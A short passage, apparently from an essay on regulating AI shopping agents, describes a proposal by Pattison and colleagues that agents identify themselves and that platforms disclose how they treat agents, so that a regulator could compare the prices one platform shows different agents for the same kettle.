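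Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Signatures could make the platforms' duty easier to enforce. With the cooperation of the agents' developers, a regulator could request the page for the same kettle under two agents' signatures and compare the prices.
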